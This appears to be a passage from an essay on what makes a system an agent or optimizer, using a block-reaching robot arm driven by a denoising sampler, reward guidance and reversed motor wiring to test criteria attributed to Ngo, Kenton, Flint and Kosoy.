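Suppose the gripper is 10 cm from a block and covers half of the remaining distance before each new image, so the distances are 10, 5, 2.5 cm and so on. If someone moves the block 3 cm further away when 5 cm remain, the distance becomes 8 cm, then 4, then 2, and the control loop still brings the gripper to the block. If the robot had instead generated one complete movement at the start and carried it out blindly, it would have stopped 3 cm short, however well the denoising loop had converged.

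A sampler can be distilled into a network that produces a whole movement in a single step, without a denoising loop. If this network generates the same movements as the original sampler, the robot will still recover when the block is moved, even though the computer no longer contains any attractor dynamics. Without the control loop, the robot would not recover.

The denoising loop has a larger role if it also chooses between movements. In one common design, the sampler adds the slope of a reward function to each update, so that the movement becomes more rewarding as it becomes less noisy. An ideal version of this sampler returns each movement with a probability proportional to p · exp(r), where p is its probability under the recorded data and r is its reward. A movement that is 1,000 times as rare in the recordings as another is then about equally likely to be returned if its reward is 7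 points higher. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes the sampler pick the best movement almost every time, and setting them to zero makes it only imitate the recordings.

This planner comes much closer to meeting Ngo's criterion than an image sampler does. It represents a sequence of actions, often along with the positions they should lead to, and favours sequences that score well. The denoising loop does the planning here, but it still does not provide the recovery, because if a block moves, the system has to observe it again before it can make a useful plan.

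Suppose someone reverses the motor wiring. At 10 cm the network commands a move of 5 cm towards the block, but the gripper moves 5 cm away. At 15 cm it commands 7.5 cm, and the distance grows to 22.5 cm. The control loop that corrected for a moved block now makes every error worse, because the finished network cannot adapt when its actions have different effects.

Retraining would solve the problem, but where the solution comes from depends on the training data. If the recordings come from people operating the robot by remote control, those people will find out that the motors are reversed and adapt their commands, and the network will copy them. If the recordings pair commands with the positions that followed, even aimless movements will show that a command to go left moves the arm right, and a planner with a reward for reaching the block can use this. In that case, the training process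 and the reward together pass the causal test without a person who adapts.

The reward function is often itself a trained network that predicts how well a movement will turn out, so the planner resembles the reinforcement learning system with a critic, in which an actor chooses the action that the critic rates most highly. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies the actor and the critic as two separate agents. The actor responds to changes in the world only through the critic, and the critic aims only at accurate predictions. Kenton and colleagues say that someone who modelled the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system does not try to influence the world. The same system appears as one agent that does try to influence the world if we describe it with fewer variables.

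The robot also looks different at each scale. The sampler alone changes a list of numbers until it describes a realistic movement. The reward network alone outputs a number. The system steers the block's position only if it is modeled as including the camera, the arm and the training process. This would probably not surprise Flint, who answers a similar question about a person trying to earn money. The person needs a working liver, but Flint thinks it is a mistake to expect an answer to whether the liver is the part that does the optimizing.

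The robot would meet Kosoy's requirement if its network also received its recent commands and their results, and had been trained on many robots whose motors respond in different ways. With reversed wiring, its first command would still take the gripper from 10 cm to 15 cm. The next input would show that the arm had moved the wrong way, and a well-trained network would reverse its commands, bringing the distance to 7.5 cm and then 3.75 cm. This robot would pass the causal test without retraining. The ability would come from how the network uses its recent history, and a one-step version could have it too.
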